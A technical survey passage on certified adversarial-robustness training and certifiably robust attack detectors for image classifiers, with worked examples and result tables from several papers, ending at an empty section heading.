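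The same restriction affects the choice of architecture. Extra layers normally help a network fit its training data, but with IBP training, certified accuracy on the training images peaked at seven layers and then fell. Wider layers continued to help. Doubling the width of CNN-7, the field's standard seven-layer convolutional test network, raised IBP's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images at 2/255 from 55.85% to 56.18%.

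### Smoothing the loss

If jumps and local optima are the problem, a smoother loss should let the tighter bounds win. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, tested this by replacing the loss at the current weights with its average over random nearby weights:

smoothed loss at θ = average of L(θ + e)

Here θ stands for all the weights, and e is noise drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Under mild conditions, the smoothed loss is continuous and differentiable everywhere, and its local optima are shallower than those of the original loss.

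In the example with the jumping slope, CROWN's bound at w = 0.1 had a gradient of +1, pointing away from the jump. With σ = 0.1, some of the random values of w fall below zero, where the bound is 1. The gradient of the average is about −1.6, so training now moves w towards the better side of the jump. On a small convolutional network, σ = 0.000001 was too little smoothing to remove a bad local minimum, 0.00005 removed it, and 0.0005 was too much and made the loss almost flat.

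Computing the average exactly is impossible for a real network, so Balauca and colleagues tried two approximations. The first, PGPE, perturbs the weights in random directions, compares the losses on opposite sides, and moves the weights towards the lower losses. It doesn't need the gradient of the bound. The table shows certified accuracy for a three-layer network. CROWN appears in the paper under its other name, DeepPoly. A complete verifier checked all the networks.

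| Dataset and ε | IBP, ordinary gradient | CROWN, ordinary gradient | IBP, PGPE | CROWN, PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23% | 90.04% | 87.02% | 91.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23% | 66.69% | 74.00% | 74.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69% | 36.72% | 34.09% | 38.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72% | 22.97% | 21.75% | 22.19% |

With PGPE, CROWN beats IBP in every row. CROWN with PGPE also beats IBP with ordinary gradients at the two small radii, but the latter remains best at the large radii. On an even smaller MNIST network, training with α-CROWN bounds raised certified accuracy slightly further, from 85.00% to 85.15%.

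PGPE needs many loss evaluations per step (256 samples in these tests), so it suits only small networks. The second approximation, randomised gradient smoothing, averages the ordinary gradients at just two randomly perturbed sets of weights and is up to 40 times faster. Its theoretical basis is weaker because averaging gradients does not reveal a jump. In the example at w = 0.1, the average is about +0.84, which still points the wrong way. The method nevertheless improved results on larger networks. The next table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, including results for MTL-IBP, which combines attacks with IBP.

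| Network | Parameters | IBP | MTL-IBP | CROWN | CROWN, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five layers | 281,000 | 45.36% | 53.81% | 53.16% | 54.91% |
| Five wider layers | 1.25 million | – | 56.36% | – | 59.34% |
| CNN-7 | 17.2 million | 55.99% | 63.24% | – | – |

Smoothed CROWN training is the best method on both five-layer networks, but CNN-7 was too large for it. MTL-IBP's result on CNN-7 is the highest in the table. The paradox has exceptions, since CROWN beat IBP by almost eight percentage points in the first row without any smoothing. Zhang and colleagues had also found backward margin bounds better than IBP at this small radius. Balauca and colleagues caution that jumps, roughness and local optima may not be the only causes of the paradox.

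### Combining attacks with bounds

Most of the best recent methods keep IBP but reduce its influence by combining it with a PGD attack, so that training no longer has to make the IBP bounds tight over the whole perturbation set. The drawback is that the training loss is no longer an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

COLT, which Balunović and Vechev introduced in 2020, attacks the network's hidden layers. It builds a convex region containing all the values a hidden layer can take, searches that region for the values with the largest loss, and trains on those. The region may also contain values that no input can produce. In the running example, Fast-Lin's lines allow h1 + h2 = 3, so the attack could find a margin of −0.5, although the true minimum is 0.5. The search can also miss the worst values in the region, so the loss may be higher or lower than the true worst-case loss.

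TAPS similarly uses IBP for the early layers and a PGD attack for the rest. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) describes TAPS's main improvement as connecting the gradients of the two parts. Training can then adjust the early layers to shrink the region the attack searches. The IBP part is sound, but the attack on the later layers may again miss the worst case.

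SABR first attacks the input, then applies IBP to a small box around the point the attack found. The box lies inside the perturbation set and is a fixed fraction of its size. IBP's intervals are much tighter over a small box, but the bounds don't apply to inputs outside it, so SABR's loss is too low if the worst input lies elsewhere. SABR can also multiply the bounds by a constant below 1 before each ReLU, in which case they may not hold even inside the box.

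CC-IBP and MTL-IBP use the full perturbation set but give the IBP bounds only a limited weight. Both come from *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*. Let η be the share given to IBP, between 0 and 1. CC-IBP mixes the margins and then computes the loss, while MTL-IBP computes two losses and mixes those:

- CC-IBP: L( (1 − η) · margins at the attacked input + η · IBP margin bounds )
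- MTL-IBP: (1 − η) · L(margins at the attacked input) + η · L(IBP margin bounds)

Both are adversarial training when η = 0 and IBP training when η = 1. De Palma calls a loss expressive if a parameter can move it continuously from adversarial training to IBP training without the loss ever decreasing. SABR is also expressive, with the size of the box as the parameter.

If the attack finds the true worst input, the CC-IBP and MTL-IBP losses are still upper bounds, because adding some IBP can only raise them. But there is no way to tell during training whether the attack succeeded. In the running example, PGD finds the worst case when it starts from (0.5, 0) but gets stuck at (−0.5, 0). The table shows the loss in both cases, with η = 0.1 and a SABR box a quarter as wide as the full square. The true worst-case loss is 0.474.

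| Training loss | Attack succeeds | Attack gets stuck |
|---|---|---|
| PGD attack alone | 0.474 | 0.079 |
| SABR | 0.693 | 0.079 |
| CC-IBP | 0.554 | 0.116 |
| MTL-IBP | 0.597 | 0.241 |
| IBP | 1.701 | 1.701 |

When the attack gets stuck, all the combined losses fall below the true worst-case loss. Even a combined loss close to zero therefore doesn't prove that the network is robust at that training input, whereas an IBP loss below ln 2 does. A verifier has to check networks trained with the combined methods once training is finished.

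This check usually requires more than IBP, because the networks have only partly adapted to IBP. De Palma's experiments are typical in using only IBP bounds for training and a branch-and-bound verifier with α,β-CROWN bounds afterwards. The verifier spends up to ten minutes on each test image.

Mao and colleagues compared several of these methods on the same four-layer CIFAR-10 architecture. The table includes IBP-R, which combines adversarial training with a penalty on the size of the ReLU relaxations. "Ratio" is the true width of the output range divided by IBP's width. The accuracies for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier papers.

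| Method | Clean, 2/255 | Ratio, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Ratio, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 81.2% | 0.001 | – | 69.3% | 0.007 | – |
| COLT | 78.4% | 0.009 | 60.7% | 51.7% | 0.057 | 26.7% |
| IBP-R | 78.2% | 0.033 | 62.0% | 51.4% | 0.124 | 27.9% |
| SABR | 75.6% | 0.182 | 57.7% | 48.2% | 0.950 | 31.2% |
| IBP | 63.0% | 0.803 | 51.3% | 42.2% | 0.977 | 31.0% |

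Clean accuracy falls as the ratio rises, at both radii. At 2/255, COLT and IBP-R have the highest certified accuracies even though IBP bounds are very loose on their networks, because a stronger verifier can compute tighter bounds. At 8/255, the two methods with nearly exact IBP bounds do best. Training therefore needs only a little IBP for small perturbations but still seems to need a lot for large ones.

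### Fairer comparisons

Papers on certified training used to compare methods that had been run with different training schedules, verifiers and amounts of tuning. *CTBENCH* (2024) put the main methods into one library and tuned them systematically. Almost all of them did better than their original papers had reported, and the advantage of newer methods over older ones shrank considerably. Networks trained with different methods also made many of the same mistakes.

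In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) argue that even well-tuned comparisons can mislead if they report a single result per method. Clean and certified accuracy trade off, and settings such as η determine the balance between them. *CTBENCH* tuned for certified accuracy, which markedly lowered clean accuracy on some benchmarks. Kaulen and colleagues instead searched for each method's Pareto front, the set of results where neither accuracy can rise without the other falling. They ran 300 training trials per method and benchmark, used quick bounds to select promising networks, and checked those with α,β-CROWN.

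The search improved on most published results. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, SABR gained more than one percentage point in both clean and certified accuracy, and CROWN-IBP gained nearly six points in clean accuracy. SABR tended to be best for high clean accuracy and MTL-IBP for high certified accuracy. At 8/255, IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP all contributed to the combined front, with modest differences between them. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at large radii has stalled.

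They also criticise the common practice of tuning on the test images, though they followed it in their main experiments to keep their results comparable with earlier ones. When they tuned on separate validation images, every method's front on CIFAR-10 was worse. Published accuracies therefore probably overestimate accuracy on new images.

### Learning from a robust teacher

De Palma uses distillation to recover some of the accuracy that certified training loses. An adversarially trained network serves as the teacher for a certifiable student with the same architecture. The student trains with CC-IBP plus a penalty if its features (the values just before the last linear layer) differ from the teacher's.

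The penalty covers the perturbation set in the same way as the CC-IBP loss. For each feature, it mixes the student's value under attack with the lower and upper IBP bounds to get a short interval, then adds the squared distance from the teacher's value to the farther end. Suppose the teacher's value is 1, the student's value under attack is 1.2, and the IBP bounds are 0.5 and 2.5. With η = 0.1, the interval runs from 1.13 to 1.33, so the penalty is 0.33², or about 0.11.

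The next table shows averages over six training runs. ImageNet64 contains ImageNet images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels.

| Dataset and ε | CC-IBP: clean | CC-IBP: certified | With teacher: clean | With teacher: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.83% | 63.51% | 81.59% | 64.43% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.13% | 34.89% | 55.18% | 35.05% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 41.31% | 26.45% | 43.86% | 27.61% |
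| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 26.41% | 13.56% | 28.62% | 14.12% |

The teacher for the first row reached 88.23% clean accuracy, but the verifier could certify only 1.2% of the 500 images it checked. The student therefore learned from the teacher's features without becoming as hard to verify. Teachers with ordinary training helped less, so the teacher's robustness matters.

At 8/255, certified accuracy hardly changed, and the teacher still had much higher clean accuracy, at 78.16%. Melis and colleagues, who combine a robust teacher with an IBP term differently, also call the remaining gap at larger radii an open problem.

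### Certified accuracy in 2026

Konstantin Kaulen contributed six networks to the 2026 verification competition, all trained with MTL-IBP in CTRAIN, an open-source library for certified training. Ladner and colleagues report the results of checking all 10,000 test images for each network using α,β-CROWN, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The last column is the certified accuracy plus the share of images that timed out, which is the most a better verifier could certify.

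| Dataset and ε | Network | Clean | Certified | Time-outs | Certified at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
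| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 timed out, nearly half of them on the wide network at 2/255. This network has a lower certified accuracy than the narrower one, but settling the timed-out checks could show that it is more robust.

Longer time limits for verification may not help much. Kaulen and colleagues found the same Pareto fronts on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 100 seconds per image as with 1,000. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, the shorter limit cut total verification time from 1,311 hours to 208. They recommend that researchers aim for networks that are quick to verify instead of allowing more time per image.

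At 8/255, verification is no longer the main obstacle. Even if every image that timed out were robust, the first network's certified accuracy would be only 36.83%. The network classifies at least 20% of the test images correctly when they are unaltered but misclassifies them under some permitted perturbation.

Since Gowal and colleagues' 2018 IBP results, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen from 50.02% to 66.04% at 2/255, but only from 32.04% to 35.49% at 8/255. Clean accuracy at 8/255 has improved more, from 49.49% to 57.19%. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limitations at this radius, where 1-Lipschitz networks do better. The architecture of a 1-Lipschitz network guarantees that no score changes by more than the largest change to any input coordinate, so a margin above 2ε at the clean input proves robustness without bounds on the hidden neurons.

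## How can a network be trained to detect attacks with a proof?

The training methods described so far aim to make a network classify every permitted input correctly. A network could instead reject inputs that look attacked. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) gives two reasons for doing this. Robust classifiers still make many errors on complex datasets, and they usually generalise poorly to kinds of attack they weren't trained on.

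*Playing it Safe* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) describes an early detector that classifies an image before and after denoising it, and reports an attack if the two answers differ. The paper also notes that Carlini and Wagner found many detectors vulnerable to attacks that try to fool the classifier and the detector together. Laidlaw and Feizi therefore tested their own method, a classifier that can abstain, against such attacks. But a network that withstands one set of attacks may still fail against a better one.

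*Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection* (Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter, 2021) gives the classifier an abstain class, an extra output for inputs that look attacked, and adapts IBP training to it. The resulting bounds can guarantee that no permitted perturbation leads to a wrong class. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) had already used IBP to guarantee a limit on the network's confidence for inputs that belong to none of the classes and for everything within a small distance of them.

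### When has the network handled an attack?

Let y be the correct class, a the abstain class and k a wrong class. At every input there are now two margins over k:

- correct margin = score of y − score of k
- abstain margin = score of a − score of k

If the larger of these is at least 0, k does not beat both y and a. If that is true for every wrong class at every input in the perturbation set, the network always answers either y or a there. (A tie counts as a success.) The verifier therefore has to show, for each wrong class, that

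min over x of ( max of the correct margin and the abstain margin ) ≥ 0

This requirement is weaker than ordinary robustness, because the network may classify some inputs in the perturbation set and abstain on others. However, abstaining on an unaltered image counts as an error when measuring clean accuracy.

The switch between classifying and abstaining makes the condition harder to check. Suppose the scores depend on one hidden value h between 0 and 1. The wrong class always scores 0, the correct class scores h − 0.4 and the abstain class scores 0.5 − h. The clean input has h = 0.5, where the correct class has the highest score, 0.1.

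| h | Correct margin | Abstain margin | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.4 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.6 | −0.5 | 0.05 |

If we bound the two margins separately, we get lower bounds of −0.4 and −0.5, and the proof fails. But these minimums occur at opposite ends of the interval. If we average the two margins instead, h cancels and leaves 0.05. The larger margin is never below the average, so at least one margin is 0.05 or more for every h, and the network handles every input.

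The two margins don't need equal weights. With a weight ω on the abstain margin and 1 − ω on the correct margin, the mixture has the minimum

- −0.4 + 0.9·ω, if ω is at most 0.5
- 0.6 − 1.1·ω, if ω is at least 0.5

This is positive for any ω between 4/9 and 6/11. With ω = 0 or ω = 1, it equals one of the separate bounds.

In a real network, many neurons in the last hidden layer contribute to the scores. As ω rises from 0 to 1, each neuron's coefficient in the mixture changes linearly, so it changes sign at most once. The bound is linear in ω between these sign changes, so it reaches its highest value at a sign change, at ω = 0 or at ω = 1. According to Baharlouei and colleagues, Sheikholeslami's group finds the best ω exactly by sorting and comparing a list of values, which takes on the order of n·log n operations for n neurons.

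One mixture is not always enough. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, the correct margin is 1 − 3·ReLU(x) and the abstain margin is 1 − 3·ReLU(−x). One of the two ReLUs is always 0, so one of the margins is always 1 and the network handles every input. But the correct margin is −2 at x = 1 and the abstain margin is −2 at x = −1, so even the best mixture, the average, falls to −0.5. Branch and bound can solve this by giving each case its own weights. If x is at least 0, we put all the weight on the abstain margin, and otherwise on the correct margin.

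With IBP alone, the restriction to one mixture does not loosen the bound. IBP lets every neuron in the last hidden layer take any value in its interval, and for such a box the minimax theorem guarantees that the best mixture gives the same result as bounding the larger margin directly, so any looseness comes from the intervals.

### A loss with three parts

Sheikholeslami and colleagues train the classifier and the detector together, with the loss

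L = L_robust + λ1·L_abstain + λ2·L_clean

- L_robust is the largest loss over the perturbation set when only the correct class counts as a right answer.
- L_abstain also accepts the abstain class. At each input, it takes the smaller of the loss for answering y and the loss for answering a, and then finds the largest such value over the perturbation set.
- L_clean is the ordinary loss at the unaltered input.

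A network that always abstained would have a small L_abstain. The other two terms prevent this, because abstaining on an unaltered image counts as a mistake in L_clean, and L_robust falls only if the network classifies attacked images correctly.

The weights λ1 and λ2 set the balance between clean and certified accuracy. Baharlouei and colleagues state that raising λ2 makes networks more robust and less accurate on clean images. But λ2 multiplies the clean loss, so raising it should have the opposite effect, and either the formula or the description is probably wrong.

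Calculating L_robust or L_abstain exactly would again require finding the worst input in the perturbation set. Both groups replace these terms with upper bounds from IBP, so their training uses no backward bounds. Baharlouei and colleagues use β-CROWN only to verify networks after training, because they consider its branch-and-bound search too slow for large-scale training.

### Why one abstain class may be too few

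The attacked versions of an image may differ so much that a single abstain class can't cover them all. Baharlouei and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that has one input x and no hidden layer. One third of the inputs are real and cluster around 0, with density ½·e^(−|x|). The other two thirds come from an attacker and are split evenly between two clusters of the same shape, around −10 and 10.

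Every score is a straight line in x. With one abstain class, two lines cross at one point t, and the network abstains on one side of it. Suppose it abstains above t. For t between 0 and 10, the error rate is

1/3 + ( e^(−t) + e^(t − 10) − e^(−t − 10) ) / 6

At t = 5, the error rate is about 0.336. The network catches nearly all the attacks around 10 but misses those around −10. This threshold is only a local optimum, though Baharlouei and colleagues call it optimal. A network that always abstains has a slightly lower error rate, 0.333, because it catches every attack, even though it gets every real input wrong.

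With two abstain classes that score x and −x and a "real" class that always scores 5, the network abstains when x is above 5 or below −5. It wrongly rejects 0.67% of real inputs and misses 0.34% of attacks, so the error rate falls to about 0.0045. This example illustrates the geometry but not how much a certified network would gain, because its attacks come from a fixed distribution, whereas a real attacker can pick the worst permitted input.

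We could also keep a single abstain class and add a layer that computes its score as the maximum of several others. The network would give equivalent answers, but IBP would produce looser bounds. Suppose two abstain scores are h and 1 − h, with h between 0 and 1, and the wrong class always scores 0.4. The larger abstain score is at least 0.5, so the wrong class never wins. With the extra layer, IBP bounds each abstain score separately by [0, 1], so its lower bound is 0 for the maximum and −0.4 for the abstain margin. If the classes stay separate, the average of their two margins is always 0.1, which proves that the wrong class never wins.

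Baharlouei and colleagues compared the two designs on 400 points in a plane. With two separate abstain classes, IBP verified 14 points through an abstain class and failed on 13. With the extra layer, it verified 8 this way and failed on 21.

### Finding the weights for several classes

With M abstain classes, there are M + 1 acceptable answers and therefore M + 1 margins over each wrong class. A mixture weights these margins by ω0, ω1, …, ωM, where ω0 applies to the correct class's margin. The weights are never negative and sum to 1. The set of all such weights is called a simplex, which is a triangle when there are three weights.

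A weighted average never exceeds the largest of its terms, so the network provably handles the perturbation set if, for each wrong class,

max over weights of ( min over the last hidden layer's intervals of the mixture ) ≥ 0

The proof in the 2023 paper establishes this condition. The printed theorem reverses the mixture's sign but still requires the result to be at least 0, when it should be at most 0.

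To find good weights, Baharlouei and colleagues alternate between two steps. For the current weights, they find the hidden values that make the mixture smallest: each neuron takes its lower bound if its coefficient in the mixture is positive and its upper bound if it is negative. They then compute the margins v0, v1, …, vM at those hidden values and update each weight:

new ωi = ωi·e^(s·vi) / ( ω0·e^(s·v0) + … + ωM·e^(s·vM) )

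Here s is the step size. The update moves weight to the classes that do best where the current mixture does worst, and division by the total keeps the sum at 1. In the example with margins h − 0.4 and 0.5 − h, a start at 0.8 and 0.2 with s = 0.5 gives:

| Updates | Weight on correct margin | Weight on abstain margin | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | −0.22 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 | −0.15 |
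| 2 | 0.62 | 0.38 | −0.06 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.04 |

The third update completes the proof. Any weights on the simplex give a sound bound, so the verifier can stop there without finding the optimum.

The printed algorithm has a minus sign in the exponent, which would move the weights in the wrong direction. In the example, the first update would lower the bound from −0.22 to −0.28. The sign is probably a misprint, because the general formula in the paper's appendix leads to a plus sign. The printed algorithm also starts with all the weight on the correct class. Each update multiplies the old weight, so a weight of 0 could never grow, and every weight therefore has to start above 0.

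The search requires little computation during training because the hidden-layer intervals don't depend on the mixture. IBP computes them once per image, and each update recomputes only the last layer. The work grows in proportion to the number of abstain classes.

### From mixtures to a loss bound

Let bk be the best bound the search finds for wrong class k. At any permitted input, let S be the highest score among the correct class and the abstain classes. The difference between S and the score of k is the largest of the M + 1 margins, so it is at least bk. This is true for all the wrong classes at once, which gives

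ln( 1 + sum over k of e^(−(S − score of k)) ) ≤ ln( 1 + sum over k of e^(−bk) )

The right-hand side has the same form as the loss bound in ordinary certified training, and it replaces L_abstain. In the example, the mixture bound of 0.05 gives a loss of 0.668. This is below ln 2, so it proves that the network handles the perturbation set. The better of the two separate bounds, −0.4, would give 0.913.

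Only the wrong classes appear in these sums, so this term doesn't penalise the network for giving high scores to several acceptable classes (the correct class and the abstain classes) at once. L_clean does penalise high abstain scores, because there only the correct class is acceptable.

Baharlouei and colleagues state their theorem for the ordinary cross-entropy loss, which includes all the classes, but the bound can fail for that loss. Suppose the correct class and one abstain class both score 10 and the only wrong class scores 0. The ordinary loss is about 0.69 for either acceptable answer, while the bound is almost 0. Their proof covers the version that leaves out the terms for the other acceptable answers, which still measures whether a wrong class can score highest.

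### When the abstain classes collapse

Extra abstain classes are useful only if they catch different attacks. In the one-dimensional example, if both abstain scores start close to x, both thresholds are near 5 and the error rate is about 0.336, the same as with one abstain class.

To reach the better solution, one abstain class has to change its slope from 1 to −1. But as its slope falls from 1 towards 0, its threshold moves to the right of 5, where the other class already makes the network abstain. The error rate doesn't change, so nothing drives gradient descent further in that direction. Baharlouei and colleagues show that a local minimum lies close to this starting point. They call the collapse of several abstain classes into one "model degeneracy".

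The loss bound can reinforce the collapse. Its gradient with respect to an abstain class's output weights is proportional to that class's weight in the mixture, so this term barely changes the output weights of a class whose mixture weight is near 0.

To keep all the classes in use, Baharlouei and colleagues add a regulariser, a penalty on unwanted behaviour. They average each class's mixture weight over all the images in a batch and all the wrong classes. If the average for a class falls below a threshold τ, the penalty is proportional to

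(τ − average weight)²

For example, if τ is 0.1 and the average weights are 0.6, 0.4 and 0, only the third class adds to the penalty, and it adds 0.01. The penalty may lead to a slightly worse mixture for a particular image, but the bound remains sound. Because the penalty depends on the average weights across a batch, the method has to optimise the weights of all the images in the batch together, and the researchers limited this to 64 images at a time.

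The threshold can be very low. For ten ordinary classes and ten abstain classes, the printed formula with the recommended setting gives a minimum average weight of about 0.0045, whereas if all eleven weights were equal, each would be about 0.09.

Baharlouei and colleagues tested the regulariser on shallow networks with one convolutional layer before the output layer. Without the regulariser, results on CIFAR-10 improved as the number of abstain classes rose from one to four, then gradually declined as more were added. With ten abstain classes, the network did worse than with one, and several of the classes caught similar attacks. With the regulariser, any number from four to ten gave results close to those of the best unregularised network. The regulariser therefore helps mainly by removing the need to search for the right number. The recommended default is one abstain class for each ordinary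 class.

On MNIST, three abstain classes worked best without the regulariser. Baharlouei and colleagues caution that datasets with many more classes may need far more abstain classes than these two datasets did.

They also trained the alternative design, which has an extra layer and a single abstain class. In principle, this network can represent everything the shallow network with several abstain classes can, and more, but it gave worse results. They attribute this to looser IBP bounds during training. Its results also depended more on the number of units in the added layer than the regularised network's did on the number of abstain classes.

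### Checking a detector with backward bounds

In a backward pass, we can treat a mixture of margins as another output neuron. We combine the output weights according to the mixture, start the pass from the resulting row of coefficients, and then proceed as for an ordinary margin.

We can turn the running example into a detector by adding a neuron h5 = ReLU(x1 + 1), which is always on. The scores are:

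- wrong class: 0
- correct class: 1.8 − h1 − h2
- abstain class: h5 − 0.6

At the clean input (0, 0), the correct class scores 1.8 and the abstain class scores 0.4, so the network predicts the correct class. At x1 = 1, the correct class scores −0.2, so the network would predict the wrong class if it had no abstain class. But the abstain class scores 1.4 there, so the network detects the attack.

To prove that it does so throughout the square, we take the average of the two margins and use the earlier result h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 2:

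- 0.5·(1.8 − h1 − h2) + 0.5·(h5 − 0.6)
- ≥ 0.5·(1.8 − x1 − 2) + 0.5·(x1 + 1 − 0.6)
- = 0.5·(−0.2 − x1) + 0.5·(x1 + 0.4)
- = 0.1

The x1 terms cancel, and the network provably handles every input. Separate backward passes for the two margins give bounds of −1.2 and −0.6, neither of which is enough for a proof. IBP fails with any mixture because it allows h1 + h2 to be 4 while h5 is 0, and the best bound it gives is −0.6.

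The same substitution works with split neurons, so Baharlouei and colleagues extend β-CROWN by optimising the slopes α, the split multipliers β and the mixture weights ω together. They update the slopes with the auto_LiRPA library, the split multipliers with gradient steps as before, and the mixture weights with the exponential update. Each update of the weights takes more computation than in the IBP version, because a new mixture changes the coefficients at the start of the backward pass, so the verifier has to rerun it.

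On the shallow CIFAR-10 networks, including one with a single abstain class, β-CROWN certified one to two percentage points more of the images than IBP.

### Certified results on deeper networks

For the main comparison, Baharlouei and colleagues used the architecture from the 2021 paper, which has four convolutional layers and one fully connected hidden layer. They began training without the abstain terms, then gradually raised ε from 0 to slightly more than the value used in the test. Training on CIFAR-10 took 3,200 epochs.

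Verified error in the table is the share of test images for which the verifier could not prove that the network assigns every permitted input to the correct class or, if the network has abstain classes, to one of those.

| ε | Training | Verifier | Clean error | Verified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | COLT | its own | 48.30% | 72.50% |
| 8/255 | IBP | IBP | 50.51% | 68.44% |
| 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | IBP | 54.02% | 66.94% |
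| 8/255 | One abstain class | IBP | 55.60% | 63.63% |
| 8/255 | Several abstain classes | IBP | 56.72% | 61.45% |
| 8/255 | Several abstain classes | β-CROWN | 56.72% | 57.55% |
| 16/255 | IBP | IBP | 68.97% | 78.12% |
| 16/255 | CROWN-IBP | IBP | 66.06% | 76.80% |
| 16/255 | One abstain class | IBP | 66.37% | 67.92% |
| 16/255 | Several abstain classes | IBP | 66.25% | 64.57% |
| 16/255 | Several abstain classes | β-CROWN | 66.25% | 62.81% |

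At 8/255, the first abstain class lowers the verified error by 4.81 points compared with IBP, and the additional classes lower it by another 2.18. Using the better verifier on the same network lowers the error by a further 3.90 points.

Baharlouei and colleagues did not verify the deep single-class network with β-CROWN, so we can't attribute the whole difference between 63.63% and 57.55% to the additional classes. Their reported gain of more than five points on CIFAR-10 appears to be based on this unequal comparison. A stronger check also doesn't help every network by the same amount. For the ordinary IBP network at 8/255, the exact solver that Gowal and colleagues used lowered the verified error by only half a point, from 68.44% to 67.96%.

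The abstain classes also raise the clean error at 8/255, from 50.51% with IBP to 55.60% with one abstain class and 56.72% with several. At 16/255, both kinds of detector have a clean error more than two points lower than the IBP network's.

The verified errors of the multi-class network at 16/255 are lower than its clean error. This would be impossible for an ordinary classifier, since the perturbation set includes the unaltered image. It is possible here because abstaining counts as correct in the verified error (the last column) but not in the clean error. β-CROWN certified 37.19% of the test images, but the network classifies only 33.75% correctly when they are unaltered. So at least 3.44% of the test images count as certified even though the network abstains on the unaltered versions. The verified error does not include any harm these abstentions would cause in use.

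### Results under PGD attacks

Baharlouei and colleagues also attacked networks with 100 steps of PGD, at ε = 0.4 on MNIST and ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The table gives the share of test images on which the attack succeeded.

| Training | MNIST: clean error | MNIST: PGD success | CIFAR-10: clean error | CIFAR-10: PGD success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 2.91% | 11.35% | 49.78% | 68.48% |
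| IBP | 2.27% | 6.68% | 50.51% | 65.23% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.17% | 12.06% | 54.02% | 65.42% |
| One abstain class | 4.74% | 4.15% | 55.60% | 63.63% |
| Several abstain classes | 4.97% | 3.91% | 56.44% | 60.29% |

The networks with several abstain classes have the lowest attack success on both datasets, but on MNIST it is only 0.24 points lower than with a single abstain class. Both MNIST detectors have about twice the clean error of the IBP network.

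The CIFAR-10 attack results conflict with the verified errors. PGD succeeded on 60.29% of the images for the multi-class network, while β-CROWN put its verified error at 57.55%. An attack can't succeed on an image that a sound verifier has certified, so both figures can't be right for the same network and the same definition of success. The clean errors also differ slightly, at 56.44% and 56.72%, which suggests that the results come from two different networks. For the single-class network, the PGD figure equals the verified error exactly, so it may have been copied from there and not measured by an attack.

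The paper also does not specify which loss the attack maximised. An attack that only lowers the correct class's score may push the input into an abstain class, in which case the attack fails. To test a detector properly, the attack has to search for an input where a wrong class scores higher than the correct class and every abstain class.

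## Is detecting an attack easier than classifying the attacked input?

Detecting an attack looks easier than classifying the attacked image, because a detector doesn't have to work out what the image originally showed. *Playing it Safe* illustrates this with two classes of points in a plane. A robust classifier needs a complicated boundary between the neighbourhoods of the training points. If the classifier may abstain, it can leave areas where the classes are hard to separate unassigned and use a simpler boundary.

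In practice, most detectors have failed against attackers who took them into account. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods with such attacks. Many detectors compute a score from the network's outputs or hidden values, and an attacker who knows the formula can keep that score low while changing the classification. *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) tested four standard detectors with attacks targeting each one's own score, using pixel changes of up to 8/255. Between 97% and 100% of the images that fooled the classifier also escaped detection.

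### From a detector to a classifier

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the two tasks are closely linked. He calls a detector robust on an input x at distance ε if it classifies x correctly and, for every input within ε of x, either gives the correct class or refuses. Any such detector yields a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2. Given a possibly altered input x̂, the classifier works as follows:

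1. Run the detector on x̂. If it gives a class, output that class.
2. If it refuses, search all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and output the detector's class for that input.
3. If there is no such input, output a random class.

Suppose an attacker has moved x to x̂, a distance of at most ε/2. Step 1 can't output a wrong class, because x̂ is within ε of x. Any input found in step 2 is at most ε/2 from x̂, and therefore at most ε from x, so the detector can't misclassify it either. The classifier never reaches step 3, because x itself is within the search distance and the detector accepts it.

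For example, let x = 0 and ε = 2 on a number line. The detector answers correctly at distances up to 0.8 from x, refuses to answer between 0.8 and 2, and gives a wrong class beyond 2. If the attacker moves the input to 1, the detector refuses, and the classifier searches for accepted inputs within a distance of 1. This search covers 0 to 2, where every accepted input has the correct class. If the attacker moves the input to 1.5, the search covers 0.5 to 2.5 and may return a wrong class from beyond 2. The guarantee therefore holds only up to a distance of 1, half of ε. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

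### From a classifier to a detector

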